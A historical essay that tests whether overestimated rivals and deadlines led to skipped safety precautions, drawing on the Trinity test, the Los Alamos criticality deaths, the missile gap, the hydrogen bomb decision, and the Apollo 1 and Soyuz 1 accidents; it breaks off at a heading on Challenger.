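The first atomic explosion, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. That spring, two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, had warned that radioactive dust might fall on people living nearby. Hirschfelder recalled that few colleagues believed them but nobody dared to ignore the warning. The project prepared teams to measure radiation, and soldiers with trucks to evacuate people if necessary. In May, scientists rehearsed for the test by exploding about 100 tons of TNT that contained a little radioactive material.

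The leaders did not warn residents or wait for better weather, though both were obvious precautions. The chief meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, had preferred other dates because storms could bring fallout down in concentrated patches. Groves wanted a result for President Harry Truman, who was about to meet Joseph Stalin at the Potsdam conference opening on 17 July. The team waited about an hour and a half for the rain to stop but did not postpone the test to another day.

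Afterwards, monitors found high radiation around 20 miles away, where a family was living, but nobody evacuated them. Some cattle suffered burns. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves five days later that any similar test should be held at a site with no people within 150 miles.

In this case a safety step was dropped and risk rose, but Germany was no longer a rival, so the Potsdam deadline best explains the choice of test date. That deadline did reflect rivalry with Stalin in a broad sense, and some historians argue that Byrnes also hoped to end the war before Soviet troops joined the fight against Japan. But nobody feared that the Soviet Union would test a bomb first. Secrecy better explains the failure to warn residents. It began as protection against Germany and became a habit within the organisation, so it is plausibly a precaution that outlasted the rival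 it was meant to guard against.

### Two deaths after the war

On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night at Los Alamos, stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium and brought it closer to a chain reaction. He dropped one onto the stack, received a huge dose of radiation and died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same plutonium, using a screwdriver to hold two metal half-shells apart. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later.

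There was no longer a race with Germany to blame, and the fighting with Japan was over. Slotin was preparing to leave for a series of bomb tests in the Pacific, so another deadline may have played a part. But he did not need a screwdriver for the demonstration, and he had removed the spacers that would have kept the shells apart. The laboratory's habits are a better explanation. The laboratory tightened its rules after Daghlian's death but still let people do such experiments by hand, and it required remote control only after Slotin died.

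These habits may have begun during the race, when scientists accepted more danger to save time. But that does not explain why the laboratory kept the method for nine months after the war, when it had time to build something safer.

### If the fear had ended sooner

The smallest change that would have removed the fear of Germany is a correct intelligence report in 1942. *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account from Military History Now, suggests that British intelligence had good grounds by that summer to doubt that Germany was close to a bomb, and that sharing them might have spared the Americans the effort. This seems too confident, because Roosevelt had already approved large-scale production in June, and Groves would not accept even the stronger British evidence of late 1943 as final. To persuade him, a report would have had to prove that Germany was not close, which is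 a much larger change to history than Britain sharing what it knew.

If the Americans had somehow been convinced that there was no German bomb to fear, research would probably have continued, because the MAUD Committee and the National Academy of Sciences had both given other reasons for it. It is less clear that the crash programme would have continued. The bomb was competing with other weapons for steel, engineers and electricity, and Bush's committee warned in December 1942 that without the highest priority the project might not be worth continuing for use in the war. Fear of Germany may therefore be why the bomb arrived in 1945 rather than some years later.

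Without a German rival, Compton would have had much less reason to put the first reactor in Chicago. Even with the race, he might have used the forest site if the labour dispute had ended a few weeks earlier. If the Potsdam conference had opened later, Groves could have waited for drier weather before the Trinity test. The residents would still have had no warning, because Groves wanted to keep the bomb secret.

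## Overestimated rivals: the hydrogen bomb and the missile gap

The supposed "missile gap" of the late 1950s is an unusually clear case of overestimating a rival. Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States, and could use them to destroy most American bombers on the ground. An ICBM can carry a nuclear warhead from Russia to the United States in about half an hour. American leaders never had good figures for Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb, but they did have figures for Soviet missiles. Intelligence agencies revised these almost every year, and historians can now compare them with what the Soviet Union had. The American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, in January 1950, is a less clear case, because the Soviet Union really was working on one.

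### What the agencies forecast and what existed

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. That December, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme might be on a "crash" basis (CIA, *The Soviet ICBM Program*, 1957). They expected the Soviets to have their first 10 ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and thought they could have 100 about a year later and 500 within two or three years of the first 10. The agencies gave similar figures in August 1958 in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (published by the State Department's Office of the Historian).

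From February 1960 the agencies counted launchers instead of missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA, compared that year's forecast with the number of launchers that later analysis showed the Soviets had. The Air Force usually dissented from the main estimate.

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961, main estimate | Mid-1961, Air Force | Mid-1963, main estimate | Mid-1963, Air Force |
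|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 and 1958 | 100 to 500 possible | | At least 500 possible | |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
| *Launchers that existed* | *4* | | *91* | |

The February 1960 forecast was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961 and four to five times too high for mid-1963. The Army and Navy came closer. In August 1960 they expected 50 launchers by mid-1961, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and by June 1961 they had lowered that to "a few".

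According to a footnote to the August 1958 estimate, analysts picked the earliest figures, 100 and 500, arbitrarily to give some measure of what Soviet industry could manage. The figures were not really forecasts, but politicians did not always keep this in mind. Parkinson and Potter recount that Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified in 1959 that the Soviets might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, testified that there was no gap, because the agencies now considered what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do.

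### How the analysts went wrong

The analysts' main mistake was to infer, reasonably, that the Soviets would widely deploy their first ICBM, the SS-6, because they kept testing it. But the SS-6 was cumbersome, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. In about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better missile. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev hid this decision by boasting in February 1959 that mass production had begun, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact.

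Some of the evidence cast doubt on the forecast of a large Soviet missile force. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by July 1959, but the Soviets had carried out only 15 by late August. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that building the forecast force would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide.

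The analysts could explain away the missing sites because American spy planes had not photographed much of the Soviet Union. The flights ended on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers on a mission to photograph two suspected ICBM sites. In August the head of Army intelligence objected, in a footnote to *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that the lack of evidence was itself evidence and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". In Fairfield and Charman's terms, failing to find launch sites is weak evidence against their existence unless the search was thorough.

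Satellites made the search much more thorough. The first usable photographs arrived in August 1960, and by the following summer they had revealed two ICBM complexes. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his contacts that the missile gap was a hoax. That September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

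### Which decisions depended on the gap?

Fear of a missile gap fails a hoop test as the reason the United States began developing ICBMs, because the programme predates it. American engineers first tried to launch an ICBM on 11 June 1957, two months before the first successful Soviet test and six months before the first of the inflated estimates. The fear could still have affected how fast the programme moved and how many missiles the country bought.

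Even then, the estimates did not determine the response. President Dwight Eisenhower's officials denied in January 1960 that there was a gap, while Air Force generals publicly challenged the administration's defence policy. Several influential senators, including Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy, supported the generals, and Kennedy made the gap an issue in that year's presidential election. Robert McNamara, who became Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he learned only later that the Air Force and the CIA had produced different estimates.

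The military services' estimates of Soviet missiles matched their interests. Parkinson and Potter note that the August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which supported the services' short-term interests. The Air Force, which operated America's ICBMs, gave the highest figures for Soviet ICBMs, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Their requests for weapons followed the same order. McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* records that the Air Force wanted 600 more Minuteman missiles in hardened silos in the 1963 budget, while the Army and Navy each recommended 100. McNamara also chose 100. The Air Force may have believed its estimates, but it kept giving much higher figures than the other agencies even after satellite photographs had settled most of the argument. Missile manufacturers also had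 an interest in larger orders, although their influence on any particular decision is harder to trace.

The build-up continued after the gap had disappeared. In December 1963 the budget director, Kermit Gordon, sent President Johnson a table of how many Soviet citizens a retaliatory attack would kill. Under expected conditions, the total would be 158 million with 950 Minutemen and 165 million with 1,400. Gordon wrote in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* that a slower build-up "may now be acceptable to the Congress and the public". More than two years after the agencies had corrected their estimates, he was discussing what politicians would tolerate, which looks like momentum.

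McNamara gave a different reason in his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*. He said that the Soviets had few ICBMs in 1961 but could have built many more, so the United States had to insure itself against that. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, it would not have needed such a large arsenal. The explanation is self-serving, because it presents an excess of weapons as prudence, but it fits the September 1961 estimate. The agencies still believed that the Soviets wanted several hundred launchers, and thought there was a good chance that Soviet leaders had not yet settled on a number.

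This limits how much a correct report could have changed. The smallest change that would have removed the supposed gap is for the satellite programme to have succeeded a year earlier, after fewer failures. Kennedy would then have lost a campaign issue, and the Air Force would have found it harder to justify 600 missiles. But satellite photographs could show only the launchers that already existed, so McNamara would still have had a reason to build extra missiles in case the Soviets built more later.

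### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. American physicists had discussed the idea since 1942, but it became urgent when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Most American officials had expected that test to come years later, and this underestimate of the Soviet program prompted the debate over the hydrogen bomb.

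In October the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight who attended the meeting, including the chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, advised against it. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but that the bomb could be used mainly to kill civilians on a vast scale. Six of them wanted the United States to promise never to build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to renounce it as well.

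The advisers took the Soviet Union into account. The majority argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from making one, and that if the Soviets used theirs, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. They also recommended making more atomic bombs and improving them. The commission itself voted three to two against the crash programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff answered that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have a hydrogen bomb.

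President Harry Truman met three senior officials on 31 January 1950 and decided within minutes to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. According to accounts of the meeting, he asked whether the Russians could do it, and they said yes. American intelligence knew almost nothing about what the Soviets were doing, so Truman's question, like the missile estimates of 1957 and 1958, was about what they could do.

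A more definite overestimate followed. Two days after the meeting, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. General Herbert Loper, a Pentagon expert on nuclear weapons, then estimated in a memo the most the Soviets could have achieved, and suggested that they might already be producing hydrogen bombs. The Joint Chiefs asked for an all-out effort, and Truman approved one in March.

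Loper overestimated Soviet progress by years, but a Soviet team that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov had been working on a hydrogen bomb design since 1948. The Americans tested their first true hydrogen bomb, at about 10 megatons, in November 1952. The Soviet team tested a 400-kiloton device, powered partly by fusion, in August 1953, and a much more powerful type of hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Overestimation can therefore help explain the urgency of March 1950, but it cannot explain Truman's decision in January, which would have made sense to him even if he had known everything about Sakharov's team.

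### York's two worlds

In *The Advisors* (1976), the physicist Herbert York asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the scientists' advice. York had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government opened in 1952 to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, and he later became an advocate of arms control. He compared the real world with two imaginary ones. In both, the United States keeps improving its atomic bombs and reaches 500 kilotons in November 1952, as it really did. It then decides to develop a hydrogen bomb in response to the Soviet test of August 1953.

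York thought the Soviets would most likely have taken longer to build their more powerful bomb without American tests to spur them on or show them that it was possible. The United States would still have built one first, or at about the same time. In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets test the bomb in November 1955, as they actually did. The Americans had needed 33 months from Truman's decision to their first test. If they had started in August 1953 and taken as long, they would have tested theirs in May 1956, about six months after the Soviets.

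York argued that even this delay would not have endangered the country. The Soviets would have needed more time to turn one successful test into a usable force, and the United States already had about a thousand atomic bombs and a large bomber fleet. Waiting would have carried a modest risk but offered some chance of an agreement to do without hydrogen bombs.

The scenario does well on several of Tetlock and Belkin's criteria. York states exactly what changes and gives dates for what follows. People at the time also seriously considered this change. But it is larger than the commission's three-to-two vote makes it seem, because Truman overruled that vote and apparently saw no real alternative. The scenario requires a president willing to resist the Joint Chiefs and many members of Congress, and to keep resisting after the Korean War began in June 1950.

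The 33 months also raise a problem of logical consistency, because they include a breakthrough in early 1951, when Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out a practical design. If the United States had not been trying to build the bomb, that design might still have been unknown in August 1953, and the delay could have been longer. However, computers and atomic bombs had both improved by 1953, so a program that started late would have moved faster.

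Other countries' experience provides a check on York's timetable. Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb in July 1954 and tested a successful one in November 1957, 40 months later. China needed 32 months after its first atomic test, and France took eight years. A capable country that already knew such a bomb was possible could therefore catch up in about three years, but it might take much longer.

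York's likely scenario is less convincing than his worst case because it assumes that American restraint would have slowed the Soviets down. Sakharov, who did not make Soviet policy but was much closer to it than York, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken any American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. This objection does not affect the worst case, which already assumes that the Soviets do not slow down at all. York therefore argues fairly well that the United States could have waited safely until 1953, but his argument that waiting would have prevented the race is weak.

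### Were these races typical?

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up were both sprints against opponents who were not sprinting. Belfield mainly worries that AI researchers might one day support a similar sprint because they wrongly believe a dangerous rival is close behind. Belfield thinks fear of the missile gap may have brought forward ICBM development and stockpiling by about five years. That estimate is plausible for stockpiling but not for development, since American flight tests began before the scare.

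Belfield also repeats a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist at the RAND research institute, that a June 1961 estimate found "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs. But the June estimate was 50 to 100, and the September estimate was still 10 to 25. The figure of four comes from later analysis. By late 1961, American leaders knew they were well ahead, but not that the Soviet Union had almost no ICBMs.

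One reader objected that Belfield's essay relied on hindsight. When leaders are uncertain and a mistake could let a murderous regime win, the reader argued, assuming that the rival is slow may be the worse choice. Belfield largely agreed, calling the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 defensible, but pointed out that neither build-up stopped when correct information finally arrived. This suggests that much of the blame lies with momentum rather than overestimation.

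Another reader objected that two chosen cases cannot show whether people usually overestimate their rivals. Belfield accepted this too and described the essay as a cautionary tale. The essay mentions other examples, including a "bomber gap" in the mid-1950s. John Eisenhower's *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* shows that American agencies predicted in 1957 that the Soviets would have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960, then cut the estimate to 100 to 200 a year later. But Belfield also notes that the Americans had underestimated how quickly the Soviets would get the atomic bomb.

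Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND strategist, had already tried to settle the question. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) collected every long-term prediction of Soviet missile and bomber numbers in the defence secretary's annual statements from 1962 onwards that could be checked by 1972. There were 51, each with a high and a low figure.

| Weapon | Predictions | Midpoint too high | High figure too high | Average midpoint as a share of the actual number |
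|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |

These percentages make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because much of each total already existed or was under construction when the forecasts were made. If we count only launchers that the Soviets had not yet started, the actual increase in ICBMs was about three times the midpoint of the secretaries' forecasts.

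The result refutes the common belief at the time that Americans always overestimated the Soviet Union. But the 51 predictions provide less evidence than 51 independent ones would, because they came from a few officials and concerned the same Soviet build-up. One mistaken belief, that the Soviets would be content with a small force, could have produced most of the errors. The predictions also cover only offensive weapons. An article in The New York Review of Books argued that Washington repeatedly reacted to a false alarm about Soviet missile defences between the late 1950s and the early 1970s.

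The test also doesn't cover the missile gap, which Wohlstetter acknowledged was an overestimate. He added that the agencies had underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe, and that the two errors roughly cancelled out. Large errors were normal, and he suggested that forecasters overcorrect after a public mistake. They had been late in predicting the first Soviet ICBM test, then predicted too many ICBMs, then too few.

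Wohlstetter's second objection was that overestimating a rival need not cause haste. A frightening estimate leads to more effort only if the effort seems likely to work. In *Rivals, but No "Race"*, he pointed out that McNamara decided against a large missile defence because the expected Soviet force was too big for it to stop. In the early 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defences partly because planners underestimated how soon they would face ICBMs.

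### Did the mistakes cost any safety steps?

Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that a leader who wrongly believes its lead is small will take more risks. The missile gap should be a good test, because the United States was ahead but thought it was falling behind. However, the United States spent much of the extra money on missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, which could survive an attack, so a president had less need to launch them on an uncertain warning. Having more missiles may still have made war more dangerous, but that added risk would not have come from skipping a safety step.

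The worst accidents in the two programmes had little to do with overestimating a rival. In March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium that they had thought almost inert added to the explosion. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. Nobody had understood the hazard that caused the unexpected yield, but the commanders also went ahead although the winds had become less favourable, which looks more like a neglected precaution. Any pressure to hurry came from a real rival, since the Soviets had tested their own device seven months earlier.

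The deadliest accident happened on the Soviet side. On 24 October 1960 a new ICBM exploded on its launch pad, killing Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, and dozens of others. Technicians had been repairing the missile while it was full of fuel, although it would have been safe to drain it first. Nedelin reportedly wanted a launch before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November. Soviet leaders knew how few ICBMs they had, so the accident is consistent with taking risks to catch up, but the anniversary could also explain the rush.

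Keeping hydrogen bombs on the ground in peacetime is the best candidate for a simple safeguard that the United States gave up because it overestimated a rival. In 1958 the Air Force began testing flights that kept bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board, because Soviet missiles might destroy the bombers on the ground with little warning. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 on one of these flights broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

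All five links are present in this case. The Soviets had about four ICBM launchers at the time, so correct figures would have weakened the argument for the flights, though perhaps not enough to stop them, since Soviet bombers and submarines were also a threat. The flights continued until another B-52 crashed in Greenland in January 1968. By then the Soviet Union had more than 700 ICBM launchers, so the fear that had prompted the flights was now justified.

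## Deadlines that squeeze out testing: the Moon race

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy proposed landing an American on the Moon and bringing him back before the end of the decade. Such a public deadline could compress schedules. In January 1967, a fire killed three American astronauts on the launch pad, and in April a Soviet cosmonaut died when Soyuz 1 crashed. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) published its investigation of the fire within months, and many Soviet diaries and recordings have become available since the end of the Cold War.

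### Where Kennedy's date came from

The deadline grew out of rivalry with the Soviet Union. In April 1961 Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson whether the United States had "a chance of beating the Soviets" by putting a laboratory in space, flying around the Moon or landing on it.

Once Kennedy had set the date, it no longer depended on news of the Soviets. In September 1965, Apollo's funding was reaching its peak and the Americans were already working at full speed towards a landing, but NASA's head, James Webb, was unsure whether anyone was racing them. He asked the CIA how likely it was that the Soviet Union had a programme to land someone on the Moon, according to The Space Review.

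NASA also had a financial reason to hurry. *Chariots for Apollo*, Apollo Explorer's history of the spacecraft, describes how George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, argued that slowing down would mean paying the workforce for longer. So NASA would probably have kept the same deadline even if the Soviets had given up on the Moon in 1966. Rivalry explains why NASA had a deadline, but by 1967 the deadline could have left too little time for testing even without further Soviet competition.

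### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in their spacecraft, on top of an unfueled rocket. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. A fire started, probably from an electrical spark. The rising pressure held the inward-opening hatch shut, and the crew died from breathing toxic gases.

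In NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, the review board called the test conditions "extremely hazardous", but the organisations responsible for the test had not classed it as hazardous. The Kennedy Space Center therefore did not use its existing precautions for hazardous operations, and no fire or medical teams were at the pad.

In 1964 Emmanuel Roth, a medical researcher, had already warned NASA that most fabrics would burn violently in pure oxygen, as Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* recounts. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric warned Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft programme, about fires on the ground. But NASA had tested and flown its earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft with pure oxygen, and nothing had gone wrong. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences concluded in *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) that this success had made people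 complacent. It could find no other explanation for why hundreds of highly trained people, including the astronauts, had missed the danger.

There is also good evidence of schedule pressure. In late 1965 Apollo's director, General Samuel Phillips, led a review of North American Aviation, the company building the spacecraft and one stage of the Moon rocket. In a covering letter included in *The Phillips Report*, he told the company that he could find no "substantive basis for confidence in future performance". His team found that the rocket stage kept falling further behind even after managers had deleted some of its tests, and described the spacecraft's ground tests as "delayed and compromised". Mueller told the company's president that NASA had cancelled seven test models and flight spacecraft to limit costs and relieve the schedule.

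These documents support the first four of the five links. The fifth, between the lost tests and the fire, is harder to establish. If haste was the main problem, we would expect NASA to have skipped precautions that took a long time and kept those that took almost none.

| Missing precaution | Would it have taken long? | Reason in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and medical teams at the pad | No | Nobody had classed the test as hazardous |
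| A signed list of unfinished work before the test | No | Officials had agreed orally to go ahead |
| Strict limits on flammable materials | Probably | Standards were too low, and engineers mostly tested materials one at a time |
| A hatch that opened quickly | Yes | NASA feared that it might open by accident in space |
| A vibration test of the complete spacecraft | Yes | The board gave no reason |

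The missing fire team is the most informative piece of evidence. As a rough guess, NASA had a 20% chance of omitting such an easy precaution if haste was the main reason, and a 90% chance if nobody had recognized the danger. That favours the unrecognized danger by 4.5 to 1, or 6.5 decibels. The hatch also favours that explanation over haste, because NASA had weighed one safety risk against another. Grissom's Mercury capsule had sunk in 1961 after its hatch blew open too early.

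The evening before the test, staff received 209 pages of revisions to the procedure, too late to study them properly, but the board found that this did not contribute to the accident. Poor wiring and workmanship probably did. A slower programme might have caught more of those faults, but it might still have run the same test in pure oxygen. Within days of the Apollo fire, an oxygen fire killed two airmen in an Air Force test chamber in Texas, where nobody was preparing for a launch.

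The best explanation is therefore a mixture of habit and a hazard that the people in charge did not understand, although Roth and Paige had understood enough to warn NASA. Haste probably made the spacecraft worse, but the evidence that it caused the fatal oversight is weak.

NASA then spent more than 20 months making changes before it launched another crew. It replaced flammable materials, designed a new hatch and classed all tests in pure oxygen as hazardous. *Moonport* notes that the review board recommended keeping the 1969 target but putting safety first. NASA still landed on the Moon in July 1969. *Chariots for Apollo* explains that the delay gave the lunar lander, the Saturn V rocket and other late parts of the programme time to catch up. Kennedy's deadline had left enough time to build a much safer spacecraft, although managers could not have been sure of that in January 1967.

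### The crash of Soyuz 1

The Soviet accident fits schedule compression better. The historian Asif Siddiqi examined the crash in NASA's *Challenge to Apollo* and again in The Space Review's *Fifty years later*. The Soviets attempted three uncrewed flights of the new Soyuz spacecraft, and all three went badly.

- *November 1966:* The spacecraft reached orbit but could not steer properly. Its self-destruct charge blew it up on the way down.
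- *December 1966:* The launch stopped on the pad. The escape rocket then fired unexpectedly and set off an explosion that killed one person and destroyed the pad.
- *February 1967:* The spacecraft came down in the Aral Sea with a hole in its base. The loss of air would have killed a crew.

Officials skipped the obvious precaution of flying without a crew until a flight succeeded. They approved a mission in which Vladimir Komarov would go up alone in Soyuz 1, three more cosmonauts would follow in Soyuz 2, and two of them would cross to Komarov's spacecraft in orbit. Komarov launched on 23 April. One of the two solar panels failed to open, and officials cancelled Soyuz 2. Komarov steered the spacecraft out of orbit by hand, but the main parachute jammed in its container and the reserve tangled with a smaller parachute. Soyuz 1 hit the ground at about 144 kilometres an hour.

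Another uncrewed flight might well have revealed the fault. The official inquiry concluded that the difference in air pressure between the cabin and the opened parachute container had squeezed the container and trapped the parachute. None of the three earlier spacecraft could have shown this, because the first blew up before landing, the second never left the ground, and the hole in the third let the pressure equalize. Engineers later suggested that factory workers had accidentally left a rough, sticky coating inside the containers of Soyuz 1 and Soyuz 2. If so, sending up Soyuz 1 empty would probably also have exposed the problem. The parachute had worked in four drop tests, so it might have worked on an uncrewed flight too, but the connection between the missing test flight and the death is much closer than in the Apollo fire.

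Why the Soviets left out that step is harder to establish. They had not launched a cosmonaut for two years, while the United States had flown ten crewed Gemini missions. May Day and the 50th anniversary of the Russian Revolution in November were approaching. Air & Space Magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* adds that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was about to attend a meeting of communist leaders in Czechoslovakia. Siddiqi thinks the American lead ultimately motivated the decision.

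The people involved gave less direct accounts. Vasily Mishin, the chief designer of Soyuz, said in 1990 that officials had always hurried the engineers, but denied that the deadlines had caused any mistakes. Both statements suited him, because the first blamed his superiors and the second defended his approval of the flight. General Nikolai Kamanin, who trained the cosmonauts, told Warsaw Radio in March 1967 that haste had killed the Apollo crew and that the Soviets were not tied to a date. Kamanin's diary is a better source. On 15 April he wrote that he was not fully confident of success but saw "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object to the launch".

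The diary makes it less likely that anyone ordered the engineers to fly a spacecraft they considered unfit. Most of the designers recommended a crewed flight. They believed they had repaired the heat shield and that a pilot could have corrected many of the earlier faults. Mishin's notes suggest that Komarov was also pressing for crewed flights. Three senior people objected at different stages, but majorities overruled them, and none of them had thought of the parachute.

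The pressure was therefore probably indirect. Designers knew that their leaders wanted a success and that their own jobs might depend on it, which made it easier to believe that the spacecraft was ready. The Soviets had launched their next uncrewed test only eight weeks after the December explosion. A similar delay in April would have missed May Day but left plenty of time before November. If the Americans had flown nothing since 1965, a two-month delay would have been much easier to accept.

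### The list of 203 faults

A more dramatic version of the story is popular online. Wee (2012) reproduces an article by the journalist Robert Krulwich. In it, Gagarin and senior technicians find 203 structural problems in Soyuz 1, and Gagarin writes a ten-page memo asking for a postponement, but nobody dares to pass it up to Brezhnev. In some versions, Komarov flies to save Gagarin, the backup pilot, and curses the Soviet leaders as the spacecraft falls.

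The account comes from *Starman*, a biography of Gagarin. Live Science's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* reported that the book's new claims depended on one former KGB officer, Venyamin Russayev, whose reliability historians could not check. In Gizmodo's *What really happened to cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov*, Siddiqi listed several errors in the account. For instance, engineers had been planning the mission since 1965, so Brezhnev did not invent it for the anniversary. The story of Komarov's curses is also very doubtful, because the antenna that could have carried his voice was in the lines of the parachute that never opened.

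Siddiqi's list did not deal with the memo, so the memo remains unsupported rather than disproved. There is better evidence for a smaller number of defects. Siddiqi, citing Mishin's published diaries, writes that technical managers at a meeting on 14 April reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft, including faults in their communications and steering systems. If the legend were true, officials would have suppressed a warning that the flight was likely to be fatal. The meeting shows instead that they discussed a long list of defects openly and still decided that the spacecraft could fly.

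### Two accidents in three months

Each of the two deadly accidents happened during the first crewed flight of a complicated new spacecraft or the preparations for it. That work would have been dangerous at any pace, so the closeness of the accidents in time does not prove that the race caused both. We also cannot tell from two accidents how much the race raised the risk, because there was no similar Moon programme without a rival for comparison.

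The comparison is more useful for testing whether laggards take risks to catch up. By 1967 the Soviets were behind, and they skipped a step that NASA, the leader, had kept. NASA had recovered Apollo spacecraft from two uncrewed flights in 1966. Stafford and colleagues' model predicts this behavior for some laggards. However, the Soviets had taken a similar risk while they were ahead, in March 1965, when Alexei Leonov made the first spacewalk although no uncrewed test of that mission had fully succeeded. They may have feared that their lead was shrinking, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, or they may have been used to taking such risks.

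After the accidents, both countries restored safety steps while the rivalry continued, which counts against the idea that the race left no room for caution. The Soviets made several uncrewed Soyuz flights and did not launch another cosmonaut until October 1968, by which time they were further behind. The accidents had evidently made taking more risks seem worse than delay.

### Did a Soviet threat send Apollo 8 to the Moon?

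In December 1968, Apollo 8 carried three people around the Moon for the first time. NASA had planned to test the lunar lander in Earth orbit but changed the plan in August. Frank Borman, the mission's commander, later said NASA made the change because the CIA had learned of a Soviet plan to send someone around the Moon before the end of the year.

The records support a different main reason. George Low, who had taken over from Shea, saw that summer that the lander would not be ready to fly in 1968. According to Apollo Explorer's chronology, Low thought a flight that year was the only way to meet the end-of-decade goal. A trip to the Moon without the lander would at least let NASA practise navigation and communication at that distance.

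The Space Review found no mention of the Soviet plans in NASA's official records of the decision or in Low's diary. This is only modest evidence that the plans did not matter, because people might have avoided writing about secret intelligence. Smithsonian Magazine's *To Boldly Go* notes that the CIA was regularly briefing Webb on Soviet plans for a lunar flight. But Borman's account is second-hand. In the version PBS quotes, he recalled that Deke Slayton, who managed the astronauts, had mentioned both the CIA report and the late lander.

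If the lander had been ready, NASA would probably have flown it in Earth orbit as planned, whatever the CIA reported. Without the CIA report, Low would still have had a spacecraft with no lander and a deadline 16 months away. The intelligence may have made it easier for others to approve his proposal. Two uncrewed Soviet spacecraft flew around the Moon that autumn, which increased the pressure, but NASA's history places these flights after the August proposal, so they could have affected only the final decision.

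Apollo 8 was risky even though NASA did not cancel a required test. The Saturn V had flown only twice, never with a crew, and had vibrated badly on its second flight. Without a lander, the astronauts would also have had no spare engine if the main one had failed in lunar orbit. The deadline might have encouraged haste before the 1967 fire, but this time NASA kept an important formal check that could have stopped the mission. It withheld final approval until Apollo 7 had tested the redesigned spacecraft in Earth orbit in October.

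### Challenger: pressure without a Moon race

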